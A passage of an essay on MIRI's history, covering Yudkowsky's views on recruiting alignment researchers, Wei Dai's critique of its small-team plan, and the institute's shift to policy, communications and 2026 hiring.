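The institute, by then called MIRI, spent the next several years on mathematical research about how ideal reasoning systems should work. In 2017 it began a second, engineering-heavy program. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that the second program had "largely failed". MIRI had employed researchers and engineers by then, but they never became the team that would build a Friendly AI.

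In 2009 Yudkowsky had wanted olympiad winners and other superstars. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, he warned that "you cannot just pay $5 million apiece" to geniuses from other fields and expect great work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He argued that these geniuses had proved themselves in fields where people learn quickly whether a result is good, and might not do as well without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were. The people paying them couldn't judge the results without Yudkowsky's close supervision, which he no longer had the stamina to provide.

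He conceded that very talented people, especially in their twenties, had better odds than "a random bloke off the street" if they were genuinely interested and had done the reading. He saw more hope in promising large prizes for completed good work, which would remove the need to pick the right person in advance. But somebody would still have to recognise good work, and by his own account almost nobody could.

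When a LessWrong reader asked about hiring Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, Yudkowsky said MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if he wanted to work on the problem. But his advisers all said that money couldn't make people at that level work on something that didn't interest them. Yudkowsky said this had already proved true of university professors.

*AGI Ruin* made one part of the essay's standard stricter. A hint was no longer enough, and a core researcher had to be able to write the whole list from scratch. "I tried really really hard to replace myself," Yudkowsky wrote, and he took still being the one to write the list, 21 years after he started, as a sign that humanity had only one person who could.

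This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might have had the knowledge and been a poor writer, but a researcher could also have known most of the arguments and preferred to work on one of them, or could have thought that half the list was wrong. He expected some of his analysis to be mistaken and said that finding the flaws took the same ability as writing it. But if he judges which corrections are good, the test will tend to select people who think like him, who are the least likely to notice what he has missed.

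### Was a small team ever a good idea?

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai argues that the institute's plan was bad even if nobody knew at the time how hard alignment would be. Defenders of the plan usually say that this uncertainty made it worth trying, in case alignment turned out to be easy. Dai had objected to the plan as early as 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to increase human intelligence.

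His main reason is still the record of failed proofs in cryptography. The whole field could at least inspect those proofs, and many people had an incentive to break them. A small team working fast and in secret would have faced a harder problem with far less scrutiny. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

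One commenter replied that if the team had really found a solution, checked it repeatedly and settled the question of governance in a sane and moral way, it should have gone ahead. Another, partly playing devil's advocate, expected that a large international project would have done no better than the MIRI of 2010, because it too would have had to settle deep philosophical questions for itself and would also have put a few people in a position to seize enormous power.

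The second reply is a fair point about power, but it doesn't address scrutiny, and an open project could get far more of that. Secrecy and speed make sense only if someone less careful is about to finish first. Yudkowsky originally wanted to finish by 2010. There turned out to be much more time, although he couldn't have been sure of that.

### MIRI's turn to policy and communications

AI development also moved away from what the essay had assumed. Yudkowsky had pictured a few programmers writing a design they understood. A modern system learns most of its abilities in training, which produces what *AGI Ruin* calls "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. Most of what matters in such a network isn't written down in a form that a colleague could check.

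In January 2024 MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, a change it had begun in 2023. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI now hoped for international agreements to halt frontier AI "for a very long time". Its *2024 Communications Strategy* aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

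Some staff disagreed. One, named only as Lisa in a footnote to the strategy update, thought that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers. The essay reportedly warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and Yudkowsky now thinks that nobody is. The devil's advocate in the 2025 discussion also objected to enhancement, arguing that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so making more of them might just bring the same disaster sooner.

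MIRI's recruiting for 2026 looks little like what the essay described. In *MIRI Comms is hiring*, posted shortly before the year began, MIRI said it hoped to add two to eight people within three months, including a social media manager, a staff writer and someone to build relationships with journalists and influencers. Most salaries would be $80,000 to $160,000, but "stellar" candidates could get much more, and MIRI gave the example of a national media figure worth $500,000 a year.

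MIRI has also been recruiting researchers, mostly to work on rules for AI. A job-board copy of its 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Governance Researcher* gives a salary of $120,000 to $200,000. An eight-week MIRI governance fellowship early that year paid $1,200 a week, whereas Salamon's first fellows had been unpaid. MIRI often suggests that technical researchers and engineers apply to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, if they don't fit what the strategy update calls its "unusual and constrained research niches".
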